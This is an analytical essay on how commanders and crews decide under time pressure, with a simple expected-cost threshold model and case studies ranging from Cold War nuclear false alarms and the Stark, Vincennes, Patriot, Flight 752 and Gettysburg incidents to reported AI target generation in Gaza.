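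The study used a two-day exercise with 194 responders from 14 agencies. In the scenario, two aircraft crashed over a city, one into a residential tower and the other into a power station. Teams sat in separate rooms and sent messages through a system that logged them. On average, an agency sent 56 messages seeking information, 30 about decisions and 16 about actions.

Five outside experts identified six issues that the agencies needed to settle together. The researchers then counted how many messages about each issue concerned other agencies. They expected trouble where an issue had no deadline, involved more than two agencies and had no clear goal from the senior commanders. Allocating resources and sorting casualties by urgency met all three conditions. Only 19 and 42 percent of the messages about these two issues concerned other agencies, compared with 50 to 78 percent for the other four.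 Agencies mostly asked about their own supplies and casualty figures.

This is suggestive, but six issues are very few, and the correlations were not statistically significant. The researchers also measured what people wrote about, not how late their decisions came. Agencies cooperated well on choosing a reception centre and on handing control to the local authority, even though neither had a deadline. Both issues involved only two agencies and had a clear goal, so we can't tell from the exercise which of those helped.

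Inertia may be a greater risk for a headquarters handling a slow-moving crisis than for an officer with 75 seconds, if the lack of a deadline does contribute to it. The officer's problem is instead that she can't tell from an approaching boat when her last chance to decide will pass.

Power and Alison, in *Redundant Deliberation about Negative Consequences*, looked for the causes of inertia by interviewing 31 British police, fire and ambulance commanders, all with at least 15 years' experience. The commanders wanted to save lives and also to avoid making things worse. When they could foresee harm from both acting and not acting, they went back and forth between the two. They worried about injuries, professional embarrassment, their organisation's reputation and later inquiries. They said that experience and a sense of responsibility helped them commit. The commanders were recalling incidents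 they had chosen because they were difficult, so the interviews can't show how common inertia is.

In *Conflict*, Shortland (2017) pointed out that psychologists had done little research on such choices in the military. In *Colliding sacred values*, Shortland and Alison (2019) drew on interviews with soldiers who had fought in places such as Iraq and Afghanistan. They theorize that soldiers stall when two values they regard as non-negotiable collide, and commit more readily when only one is at stake. For the officer, protecting the carrier's crew could collide with not killing fishermen.

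Seniority may make these choices harder. In *Avoidant authority*, Shortland, McCusker and colleagues (2023) gave 234 US soldiers eight scenarios, each with two choices between acting and holding back. Before each scenario, the researchers assigned the soldiers the role of either battalion commander or the lower-ranking company commander. Soldiers found the decisions harder in the higher-ranking role, but rank had no clear effect on what they chose.

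In the military scenarios, soldiers who felt more powerful were slightly more likely to hold back. A 20-point rise on a 100-point scale of felt power raised the odds of holding back by about 15 percent. But a soldier who quickly chooses to hold back has made a decision, so this experiment is better evidence about refusing than about freezing.

Personality probably matters too. According to *Police Perfection*, people who look for the best option are more likely to procrastinate than people who settle for one that is good enough. This habit is a particular handicap when every option is bad.

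### Starting the check too late

People can also run out of time while waiting. The psychologist J. H. Kerstholt studied this at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, using a task in which the situation gets worse while people think. *Decision making in a dynamic task environment* (Kerstholt, 1992) describes experiments in which students watched a graph of a runner's fitness, which could fall from 100 to 0, the point at which the runner collapsed. Some falls had a medical cause and needed treatment, while others were false alarms that reversed by themselves. The students could treat the runner, ask for information or wait.

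Kerstholt calculated what would happen if students waited until a runner's fitness had dropped to 25, by which point every false alarm would have reversed, assuming 5 seconds for a question and 10 for a treatment. If fitness fell by half a point per second, the students would have 50 seconds left, enough for three questions and the treatment. If it fell by two points per second, they would have 12.5 seconds, too few for even one question and the treatment, and every runner who was really ill would collapse.

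The students therefore needed to start asking at a higher level when fitness fell faster. But in the first experiment, they started at about the same level whatever the speed, even though starting at 50 left 100 seconds at the slowest speed and only 25 at the fastest. They did work faster, taking about 8 seconds instead of 13 to treat the runner once they had the relevant information, and their doses were no less accurate. But more runners collapsed, usually while the students were still asking for information. In a second experiment, students could save money directly instead of improving their chance of a bonus. They started earlier under pressure, but their performance suffered just as much.

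The officer would make the same mistake if she always started her checks when a boat was 5 kilometres away, because a boat travelling twice as fast would leave her half as much time. She should decide when to start based on the time left.

Kerstholt (1995), in *Decision-Making in a Dynamic Situation*, modelled the task mathematically and found that treating the runner without first gathering information would have worked better, but people asked for information anyway. In a report on training, *Het effect van training op de selectie van een beslisstrategie*, Kerstholt (1994) found that practice helped people combine information under pressure but did not by itself stop them from asking for information first. Commanders may therefore have to teach the choice of strategy explicitly.

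These results suggest taking reversible steps early. While the officer takes the bearing, the captain could send the crew to their stations or turn the carrier away, which might also lengthen the window. The results don't mean that the officer should fire before checking, because sinking a fishing boat is irreversible, whereas a runner can recover from a needless treatment.

### When to act and when to wait

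A simple rule shows how sure the officer needs to be before she fires. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, F the cost of acting on a false alarm, and M the cost of ignoring a real threat. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and not acting has an expected cost of pM. Acting is better if:

p > F / (F + M)

If F is three times M, the threshold is 0.75. If F is twenty times M, it is about 0.95. The software's 94 percent, if accurate, is enough in the first case but not in the second. The rule assumes that acting stops a real threat. It also requires someone to judge how bad each mistake would be, which commanders can discuss more easily before an operation than during one.

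The rule covers a choice between acting now and not acting at all. When the officer can also check first, she has to consider the deadline. Waiting pays only while the expected gain from new information exceeds the risk that the threat arrives first. Let d be the share of false alarms that the check would catch, and q the chance that a real attacker gets to act before the check is finished. If she would otherwise fire, and the check never clears a real attacker by mistake, she should wait as long as:

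(1 − p) × d × F > p × q × M

If taking the bearing would expose half of all false alarms, F is three times M, and p is 0.94, then the left side is 0.09M and the right side is 0.94qM. She should take the bearing unless q, the chance of being too late, is above about 10 percent. If she knows the boat's speed and range, that chance is close to zero, because the bearing takes 50 seconds and she has 75.

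The next table compares her choices on those assumptions, counting M as 1.

| Choice | Expected cost if F = 3 | Expected cost if F = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at once | 0.18 | 1.20 |
| Take the bearing, then fire unless it contradicts the software | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| Refuse to fire | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Insist on all three checks, one after another | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Freezing does as much harm as refusing, and so does insisting on every check, because the boat comes into range before she finishes. With F at 20, she should hold fire if she hasn't checked the bearing. If she has checked it and it doesn't contradict the software, the probability of an attack rises to about 97 percent and she should fire.

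New information has value only if it could change the decision. The redundant deliberation that Alison and colleagues describe produces no new information, so it wastes time even when it feels careful. But if p is below the threshold, the commander would be holding fire anyway, so she loses nothing by continuing to check until the window closes, unless something else needs her attention.

### How false alarms change what people do

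When a system often raises false alarms, each warning is less likely to be true, so people are right to take it less seriously. If three out of four warnings about approaching boats have been false, and nothing distinguishes the new one, the probability of an attack is 25 percent. An officer shouldn't fire on that warning alone.

People also respond in ways that the rule doesn't justify. In Kerstholt's *Decision making in a dynamic situation* (1994), 30 students looked after the runner when 25, 50 or 75 percent of the falls in fitness were false alarms. With more false alarms, the students started their diagnosis later, processed the information more slowly and performed worse. Starting later saved them some unnecessary questions, but processing the answers more slowly gained them nothing and made the runner more likely to collapse.

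On the destroyer, a history of false alarms should make the officer want more evidence before firing, but it shouldn't delay a quick check that she can abandon if the alarm turns out to be false. She could easily make the mistake of treating both decisions alike and ignoring the warning until the boat is close.

Officers can also keep distrusting a system after its faults have been fixed. Suppose engineers repair the software so that only one warning in ten is false. An officer who still expects three in four to be false will put the probability that a warning is real at 25 percent instead of 90. She may need many more warnings to correct her estimate, and a ship may not get many. The engineers should tell crews what they have changed and show them new test results. An enemy can exploit the tendency to discount warnings after false alarms by sending harmless boats towards the carrier until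 the crew stops reacting.

### How fear of blame changes the threshold

The rule is based on the harm to everyone affected, but an officer may also think about the consequences for herself. Amoroso and colleagues note that an operator who overrides the system and turns out to be wrong can expect personal blame, while one who follows harmful advice can blame the AI. This encourages people to accept recommendations.

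Suppose the officer expects four times as much blame for ignoring a correct warning as for following a false one. If she considered only her career, she would fire whenever she thought the probability of an attack was above 20 percent. Now suppose the software has given no warning, but she thinks a boat looks dangerous. If she fires and is wrong, the blame is hers alone. If she does nothing and the boat attacks, she can say that the system missed it too. If she therefore expects four times as much blame for firing wrongly as for missing an attack, her threshold rises to 80 percent. In both cases, doing what the software suggests is safest for her career.

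Fear of blame can also discourage commanders from acting on a recommendation, especially when an attack would leave visible victims and nobody would know what harm it had prevented. Shortland and colleagues cite a simulated counter-terrorism operation in which accountability shifted police officers' goals from saving lives to protecting themselves and their careers. One of the police commanders whom Power and Alison interviewed said that people in a comfortable office could spend years picking apart a single decision.

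Commanders should remain accountable for careless attacks, but a superior can judge an officer by what she knew and how she used her time. If superiors investigate overrides that go wrong but never approvals that cause harm, operators will soon learn to approve what the system recommends.

### Three nuclear false alarms

The best-known examples of people not acting on a warning come from the Cold War. Staff had to assess each warning before the missile could arrive, which would take half an hour from another continent, or ten minutes or so from a submarine near the coast.

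On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a large Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not on board. Staff contacted the satellite and radar sites directly, learned that none had detected a launch, and established within about six minutes that the alarm was false. Data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning system.

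On 3 June 1980, screens again showed incoming missiles, at first a couple and then far more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing without any clear pattern, different command posts saw different figures, and the sensors themselves showed no attack. Engineers traced the fault to a failed computer chip that cost less than a dollar. The chip caused another false alarm three days later.

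In both cases, the staff waited in the sense used here. They looked for a particular piece of evidence while the forces took reversible precautions.

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow when a satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Within minutes, Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and had faults. Staff watching the satellite's images couldn't see any missiles. Ground radar could have settled the question, but only once any missiles had come over the horizon, several minutes later. Petrov later said he had thought the odds that the warning was real were about even. The satellite had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected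 off clouds for launches.

Petrov rejected the warning before he could be sure it was false. Under the threshold rule, he was right to do so even if the warning was as likely to be real as false. Launching in response to a false alarm would have started a nuclear war. If the Soviet Union had failed to launch in time during a real attack, it would have lost some of its weapons but kept others, including those on submarines. Even if the first mistake was only nine times as bad as the second, a launch would have required 90 percent certainty that the attack was real. Petrov couldn't order a launch himself, but confirming the alarm would have pushed his superiors towards one.

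Luck played a part each time. The faulty chip produced numbers that made little sense, but another fault might have produced a convincing false attack. The sunlight caused five false missile detections rather than hundreds, and Petrov happened to have an engineer's knowledge of the system. He believed some of his colleagues would have reported an attack. Even so, a report from him would not necessarily have led to war, because his superiors could also have asked for radar confirmation.

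His superiors later reprimanded him for not filling in the log during the alarm. Some of the British fire and ambulance commanders similarly complained that keeping records while running an incident was impractical.

### What the famous cases leave out

These three cases are a poor guide to how often waiting is right. People remember them because the alarms were false and a wrong response could have been catastrophic. Someone who dismissed every nuclear warning without looking at it would have been correct all three times. No country has ever faced a real nuclear missile attack, so the record contains no case in which a warning crew could have been wrong to wait.

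Conventional warfare does include such cases. In 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark before its crew had fired a shot. Commanders might learn to fire too readily if they studied only the Stark, or to distrust every alarm if they studied only Petrov.

A more useful test is whether the evidence that reassured the staff would have looked different in a real attack. In 1979 and 1980, the satellites and radars would have detected real missiles, so checking their data could separate true alarms from false ones. Other crews can copy that check. Petrov's reasoning was weaker, because a small attack or an accidental launch would also have involved only a few missiles, and the radar would have shown nothing at that stage whether or not the missiles were real.

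Exercises that mix real attacks with false alarms can fill some of the gap. The organisers should count both the real attacks a crew dismisses and the false alarms it believes. They should also record when the crew starts checking, because a crew that reaches the right answer after the missile has landed has still failed.

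## Air-defence decisions made in seconds or minutes

In real operations, air-defence crews have both ignored attackers and fired on harmless aircraft. Warships and missile batteries record much of what their sensors detect, so investigators can often compare what a crew believed with what its equipment showed. The two best-documented cases took place in the Persian Gulf less than fourteen months apart, and the first probably contributed to the second.

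### USS Stark, 1987

On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. The crew never fired a weapon. The timeline below combines findings from Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's inquiry, which the US Navy (2018) released on request, with an account by the US Naval Institute. Distances in this section are in nautical miles.

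| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:58 | The ship's radar picks up the fighter about 70 miles away |
| 21:02 | An operator tells the officer running the control room that it will pass within 4 miles |
| 21:03 | The operator asks to send a radio warning, and the officer tells him to wait |
| 21:05 | The fighter turns towards the ship at 32.5 miles, and nobody in the control room notices |
| 21:07 | The pilot fires the first missile, and the officer notices the turn and sends for the captain |
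| 21:08 | The pilot fires the second missile, and the crew sends its first radio warnings |
| 21:09 | The first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later |

The crew had eleven minutes between radar contact and the first hit, including four after the fighter turned. The officer noticed the turn with only two minutes left and spent them trying to get people and equipment into position. Nobody was operating the weapons console. The ship's second-in-command, who had come in to discuss administrative matters, was sitting at it, and a junior officer had to ask him to get up. The operator of the fire-control radar and the close-in gun had gone to the toilet. Nobody could find the captain, who had left the bridge for his cabin without hearing that the fighter was on the ship's own radar.

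The crew skipped checks and precautions that take little time. A radio warning takes a few seconds. Arming the launchers for chaff, which confuses a missile's radar, took a crewman about 45 seconds. If the officer had ordered the launchers armed when the operator asked to send the warning, they would have been ready about five minutes before the first hit.

The crew delayed mainly because they expected the fighter to fly past. In the previous nine months, Iraqi aircraft had flown some 330 attack missions and hit 40 ships, none of them an American warship. Intelligence officers had told the Stark's officers that a deliberate attack was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. As the fighter approached, the control room crew were getting ready to write a report about it. One operator had also switched off the audible missile alarm because, he said, it went off too easily.

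Three days earlier, the crew of USS Coontz had responded differently to a similar approach. When an Iraqi fighter came within 39 miles, they asked it to identify itself, turned the ship to give its weapons a clear line of fire, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. All of these steps were reversible. The episode shows that a crew could take them in the time available, though it doesn't prove that they would have saved the Stark, because the pilot never turned towards the Coontz.

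Sharp concluded that the ship's combat system could have defended her before she took the first hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. He accused the captain of "laxness", and the captain and the officer running the control room both left the Navy. The US Naval Institute's account puts more weight on a peacetime attitude throughout the American force in the Gulf, where commanders worried about shooting down a friendly Iraqi aircraft. These explanations are compatible, because a captain who shared that attitude still had a duty to keep someone at the weapons console.

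### USS Vincennes, 1988

After the attack on the Stark, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement, which emphasised that they did not have to be shot at before they could fire. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airlines and the Iranian military. Its route led towards the ship. Seven minutes after take-off, two missiles from the Vincennes destroyed the plane, killing all 290 people on board.

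The main source is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. His team had the tapes from Aegis, the system linking the ship's radar, displays and weapons. The captain, Will Rogers, first heard of the aircraft as a possible threat about 3 minutes 40 seconds before he decided to fire. General George Crist, who reviewed the report, thought the actual decision window was less than a minute, as the aircraft came within 10 miles.

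The misidentification probably began with a signal from a different aircraft. Military and civilian aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. An operator selected the airliner on his screen as it left the runway, but his code reader did not follow it automatically. The reader stayed set to the airport's distance for almost 90 seconds. It picked up a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, possibly from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced an F-14, and someone put that label on the large screen. The airliner was sending only a code of a type that civilian aircraft use.

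The crew considered that the aircraft might be an airliner. They checked the timetable, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. One officer jumped up and said it was a "possible" commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The airliner did not answer the ship's warnings. The ship sent five of them on a military distress frequency, which airliners do not normally monitor. Those on the civilian frequency addressed an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft, and the airliner's pilots may not have realised that this meant them.

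When the aircraft was 20 miles away, the captain held fire, partly because the ship had detected no fighter radar. The altitude reports he received were correct until it was about 15 miles away. Then a petty officer began to call out, eventually shouting, that it was descending and speeding up. The tapes show that it climbed throughout the flight, and the petty officer's own console would have shown the altitude rising. The captain turned the firing key 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, when the aircraft was above 12,000 feet.

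Fogarty's team suggested that the petty officer might have confused altitude with distance on his display, or read out distances that others took for altitudes. The distance was in fact falling. Navy medical experts offered a broader explanation, "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced they know what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit that belief.

The captain relied on his air-warfare adviser, who relied on the petty officer. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the Aegis system. The adviser later said that data "doesn't mean anything" to him, because he reacted to people he had worked with and trusted. Automation bias could explain at most the crew's trust in the transponder code, and even there the code reader had probably reported a real signal. The operator attached that signal to the wrong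 aircraft.

The captain's large screen could not show altitude, but the adviser could have read it on the console in front of him. If reading it took 5 seconds and he had 25, the workload index for that check alone was 20 percent. The total workload was far higher. The captain was directing a gun battle, one of the ship's two guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment off the desks. Someone had to decide which check mattered most under that load, and nobody assigned the altitude check.

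The reviewers disagreed about whether the correct altitude would have changed the decision. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and 9 miles could still have attacked. Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent might have been "pivotal". Crist's view seems more persuasive, because the captain had already held fire once for lack of supporting evidence, and the false report of a descent seemed to provide some.

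The crew of USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had been watching the same aircraft. Operators judged it to be an Iranian airliner carrying pilgrims, and the captain decided it was no threat. Their task was easier because the aircraft was not heading for them and they were not fighting gunboats. But their judgement shows that the available data could support the right answer before the Vincennes fired.

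Mistaken beliefs also persisted after the shootdown. A member of the Vincennes crew remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the tapes show that the aircraft reached that altitude only 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell. In the first official account, Crowe said that the aircraft had been diving and had left its normal air corridor. Fogarty's report contradicted both claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Without the tapes, the inquiry might have blamed the airliner's flight path.

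Fogarty found no negligence or culpable conduct by American personnel. He stressed the shortage of time and held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly near a battle. However, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, officials faulted one officer for not adequately verifying what he told the captain. Fogarty also listed the attack on the Stark a year earlier as one basis for the captain's decision. The Stark's crew had expected the aircraft that attacked them to be harmless, which gave the Vincennes crew a reason to expect an attack.

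### What the Navy's research on stress found

In his review of Fogarty's report, Crist suggested a programme to study how stress affects the crews of complex warships, using battle simulations that would also measure human performance. The Navy later funded the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress research programme, which ran for most of the 1990s.

A group of researchers including Gary Klein interviewed naval officers about air-defence incidents. The officers spent most of their effort working out what an aircraft was and what it intended. After that, they seldom compared several responses, which was also true of the fire commanders Klein had studied earlier. This fits the Vincennes incident, where the captain responded as he did because he believed an F-14 was attacking.

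The researchers therefore designed a display that showed how a track's altitude and speed had changed over time, and set out the evidence for and against hostile intent. In simulated scenarios, experienced officers who used it spent less effort asking each other for basic data and were more likely to take defensive steps on time. A plotted line of rising altitude is harder to misread than a changing number in a table. In 1988, Crowe had similarly suggested that the large screen show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

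Other researchers trained teams to anticipate what information their colleagues would need and to volunteer it. The trained teams performed better in stressful simulations. But sharing information this way can also spread mistakes. On the Vincennes, a petty officer used every gap on the voice circuit to repeat, wrongly, that the aircraft was descending. The programme also produced training in critical thinking, which taught officers to look for evidence that conflicted with their assessment and to consider other explanations. This training addresses the Vincennes error more directly, though the results come from simulations with small numbers of officers.

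### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft in eleven days. In these incidents the software made the first mistake, unlike on the Vincennes.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the battery misidentified it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery's crew believed the missile was heading for their own battery. They had 60 seconds to decide, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). They fired, killing both airmen.

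Several safeguards failed together:

- The aircraft's transponder did not identify it as friendly. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that investigators suspected a power failure, although the equipment appeared to the Tornado's crew to be working.
- The battery was operating on its own, without its full communications equipment, so its crew had little help from the wider air picture.
- The software's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad. They covered missiles from around the world instead of the threat that Iraq actually posed.
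- Training had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, with too little practice at spotting false alarms.

The British board also concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. This is the clearest example in this section of a case where a few more seconds would have made a difference. But waiting was risky, because a real anti-radiation missile would have come closer to the crew in that time.

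The British defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigators emphasised the failed transponder and found no negligence, because the crew had fired "in perceived self-defense" under existing procedures. Those procedures still need to change, because a trained crew can follow them and shoot down a friendly aircraft.

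On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew an F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that an officer ordered the battery to make its launchers ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were. On Scharre's account, the officer believed he was only preparing for an attack, but once he gave the order, there was no time left to decide whether to fire.

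The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined the Patriot's record in the war. Over thirty days, the system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, clearly succeeding against eight and probably against the ninth. But the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

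As with nuclear warnings, real attacks are rare, so even a tiny error rate matters. Two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties is about 0.005 percent, but they made up 18 percent of the eleven targets in the board's account. The other nine were missiles.

The board identified three shortfalls. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", a problem that training exercises had already revealed. Batteries had weak links to other air-defence systems and could be "very much alone". The Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than skies full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, and changing the software, displays and training to support this.

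John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot for decades, studied the human side of these failures. He argued that automation had changed the operators' job from firing missiles to supervising a system that fires them, while the Army still trained them mostly in routine drills. Supervising requires more expertise than performing a drill, because the operator must know how the software classifies tracks, when it tends to be wrong and how to intervene in time. Hawley also doubted that people could stay alert through long uneventful periods and then take over within seconds.

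His argument points to a risk in the board's recommendation. A Patriot crew with more control but the same training would have another way to intervene but would be no better at judging when to do so. Better identification equipment would have helped even a badly trained crew, but it would not have caught every error, because a transponder can fail without the pilot knowing.

### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

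Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences prepared for a counterattack. A few hours later, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner minutes after take-off, killing all 176 people on board. Iran at first denied responsibility, but three days later a senior commander, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said the operator had mistaken the aircraft for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors because communications were disrupted, and had ten seconds to decide.

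Iran's civil aviation investigators later described a longer sequence. Soldiers had moved the missile unit and failed to realign its radar, which left its bearings wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner leaving Tehran therefore seemed to be approaching the city. The operator reported the target, got no reply and fired without the permission his orders required. By this account, he fired about 45 seconds after detecting the aircraft. Both figures could be right if the ten seconds refer to the time he believed he had left when he couldn't reach anyone.

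He fired a second missile about half a minute after the first. He did not correct the error in that time, probably because the misaligned radar gave him the same wrong picture and he had no contact with anyone who had a better one.

A Canadian government team found no evidence that Iran had planned to shoot down the airliner, and thought the operator had probably acted on his own. But it called Iran's official account misleading. It also held Iran's authorities responsible for poor command and for leaving the airspace open while their air defences were on high alert. Canada's transport safety investigators said Iran had described what happened without properly explaining why.

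The criticism of leaving the airspace open is particularly strong, because closing it would have protected the airliner whatever the operator believed. It would also have made his assumption safer, since an aircraft in closed airspace is much more likely to be hostile.

### USS Gettysburg and the risk of friendly fire today

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where Yemen's Houthi movement had been attacking ships with drones and missiles. Hours after one such attack, the cruiser's crew mistook returning American F/A-18s for anti-ship missiles and shot one down. Both aviators ejected and survived. The cruiser also fired a missile at a second F/A-18 and narrowly missed.

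The US Navy's investigation, released a year later, concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given the information available at the time. It found that he had lost awareness of the situation and that his team failed to help him regain it. Faults in the equipment for identifying aircraft and sharing data made the task harder. The ship had also had few chances to train with the rest of the carrier group, and people who might have challenged the identification did not do so forcefully enough.

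The Gettysburg and the Vincennes were both Aegis cruisers whose captains fired on the wrong aircraft after an earlier fight had given their crews reason to expect an attack. But the Gettysburg's crew had a source of information that the Vincennes crew lacked. The aircraft were flying from a carrier in the same group, and the carrier's staff knew they were returning.

Friendly fire remains a risk. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters while Iran was attacking with missiles and drones. All six airmen survived. As in Iraq in 2003, many friendly aircraft were flying in the same airspace as incoming weapons.

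### Whether more seconds would have helped

The table compares the six cases that investigators have described in detail. The last column is a judgement, since nobody can rerun the events.

| Case | Time available | What the equipment showed | A check or precaution within reach | Would more time have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark, 1987 | 11 minutes from radar contact, 2 after the officer noticed the turn | A fighter turning towards the ship | Radio warning, armed chaff | Only after the crew recognised the threat |
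| Vincennes, 1988 | Under 4 minutes for the captain, under 1 for the final decision | A climbing aircraft, plus a stray military code | Reading the altitude on a console | Possibly, but the key check took seconds |
| Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | An anti-radiation missile (wrong) | Waiting for the track to change | Probably |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Very short | A ballistic missile (wrong) | Comparing the track with other radars | Unclear |
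| Flight 752, 2020 | 10 seconds or about 45, depending on the account | A target on a false bearing | Reaching the command centre | Only with working communications |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Very short | Aircraft without reliable identification | Asking the carrier about returning aircraft | Possibly, if someone had used it to ask |

The crew of the Stark had the most time and used the least of it, because nobody thought a decision was needed. If the crew had had five more minutes before the fighter turned, the control room would probably have spent them preparing its report. Two more minutes after the officer noticed the turn might have saved the ship. A crew can gain that time by setting a distance at which it must warn an approaching aircraft and arm its defences, whoever the pilot seems to be.

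The Vincennes crew believed the information that fit their expectations. If the aircraft had been an F-14, the captain could not have waited much longer, and Crowe pointed out that operating so close to an airfield deprived the ship of much of the warning its long-range radar would otherwise have given. Operating farther from Bandar Abbas would have given the crew more time, but that would have helped only if someone had used it to check the aircraft's altitude, which was available all along.

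Identification equipment matters most in the Patriot cases. More time would probably have saved the Tornado, but a working transponder should have saved it even with no extra time. A few more seconds to look at the same false track might not have saved the F/A-18, but a connection to another radar could have shown the Patriot crew that there was no ballistic missile.

Of the six cases, only the Tornado shootdown clearly shows a crew deciding wrongly because they ran out of time. Haste contributed to the other mistaken shootdowns, but usually by preventing people from correcting an error caused by a stray code, a badly aligned radar or a group that had not trained together.

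Like the famous nuclear alarms, these cases are a selective sample, because inquiries follow disasters. The day before the Vincennes shot down the airliner, the crew of USS Halsey, another American warship in the Gulf, warned away what they took for a threatening Iranian F-14 without having to fire. To learn what makes a check work under pressure, navies would need to study incidents like this as closely as they studied the Vincennes.

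## When targets arrive faster than people can review them

An army choosing buildings to bomb usually has more control over the pace than an air-defence crew does. But the army's reviewers can run short of time if software produces targets faster than they can check them and their superiors want the targets attacked anyway.

Finding targets used to be the slow part of the work. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in an interview quoted in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* that Israel had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that in the 2021 war an AI-based system produced 100 a day. A team that could spend a week on each target at the old rate would need 730 times as many people to give each one the same attention at the new rate.

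The shortage of targets had also forced pauses. Intelligence sources told the magazine that attacking 100 to 200 targets a day left the air force with nothing of military value to hit after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In 2023 a senior officer told the Jerusalem Post that the military could, for the first time, generate targets faster than it attacked them. Human review can then become the slowest step, which gives anyone who wants more strikes a reason to shorten it.

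### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli military said it was using an AI system called Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to produce targets in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings to bomb. According to sources in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, a second system, Lavender, marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. By the military's count, it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in 2021.

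The magazine's claims about how people reviewed these targets come from unnamed intelligence personnel. The source in the targeting division who said that superiors judged staff by their output also compared the division to a factory, with "no time to delve deep into the target". Another source normally spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to check that the person was male. Sources also said that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, sometimes marking people with only a loose connection to a militant group, or none.

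| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Output rose from 50 targets a year to 100 a day | Kochavi, on the record |
| Gospel produces targets "at a fast pace" | The Israeli military, in a statement |
| Superiors judged staff by the number of targets | An anonymous source |
| Reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person | Anonymous sources |
| About 10 percent of the people marked were errors | Anonymous sources |
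| Analysts must examine each target independently | The Israeli military, in its reply |

Amoroso and colleagues also cite undisclosed sources for the rise from 50 targets to 100, but the figure comes from Kochavi's interview, which makes it the best documented in the dispute.

The military denies rubber-stamping targets. It says that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of the targets, according to The Conversation. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible, since both describe software that gathers information and people who approve the result. The accounts differ over how much analysis happens in between. Requiring an independent examination also doesn't show that one took place, because a reviewer with a long queue can approve a target in 20 seconds without one.

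RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that the evidence points to a system used more for speed than for accuracy, but that outsiders can't fully judge the reports without access to the systems. The Israeli military could answer much of the criticism by publishing how long reviewers spent on each target and how many they rejected.

If the sources are right, the shortage of time was largely avoidable. Reviewers had to establish whether the marked person was really a militant and whether he was where the bomb would fall. The second check can be urgent. A third system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the military when a marked person came home, and he might soon leave again. But the reviewers could have checked days earlier whether he was a militant.

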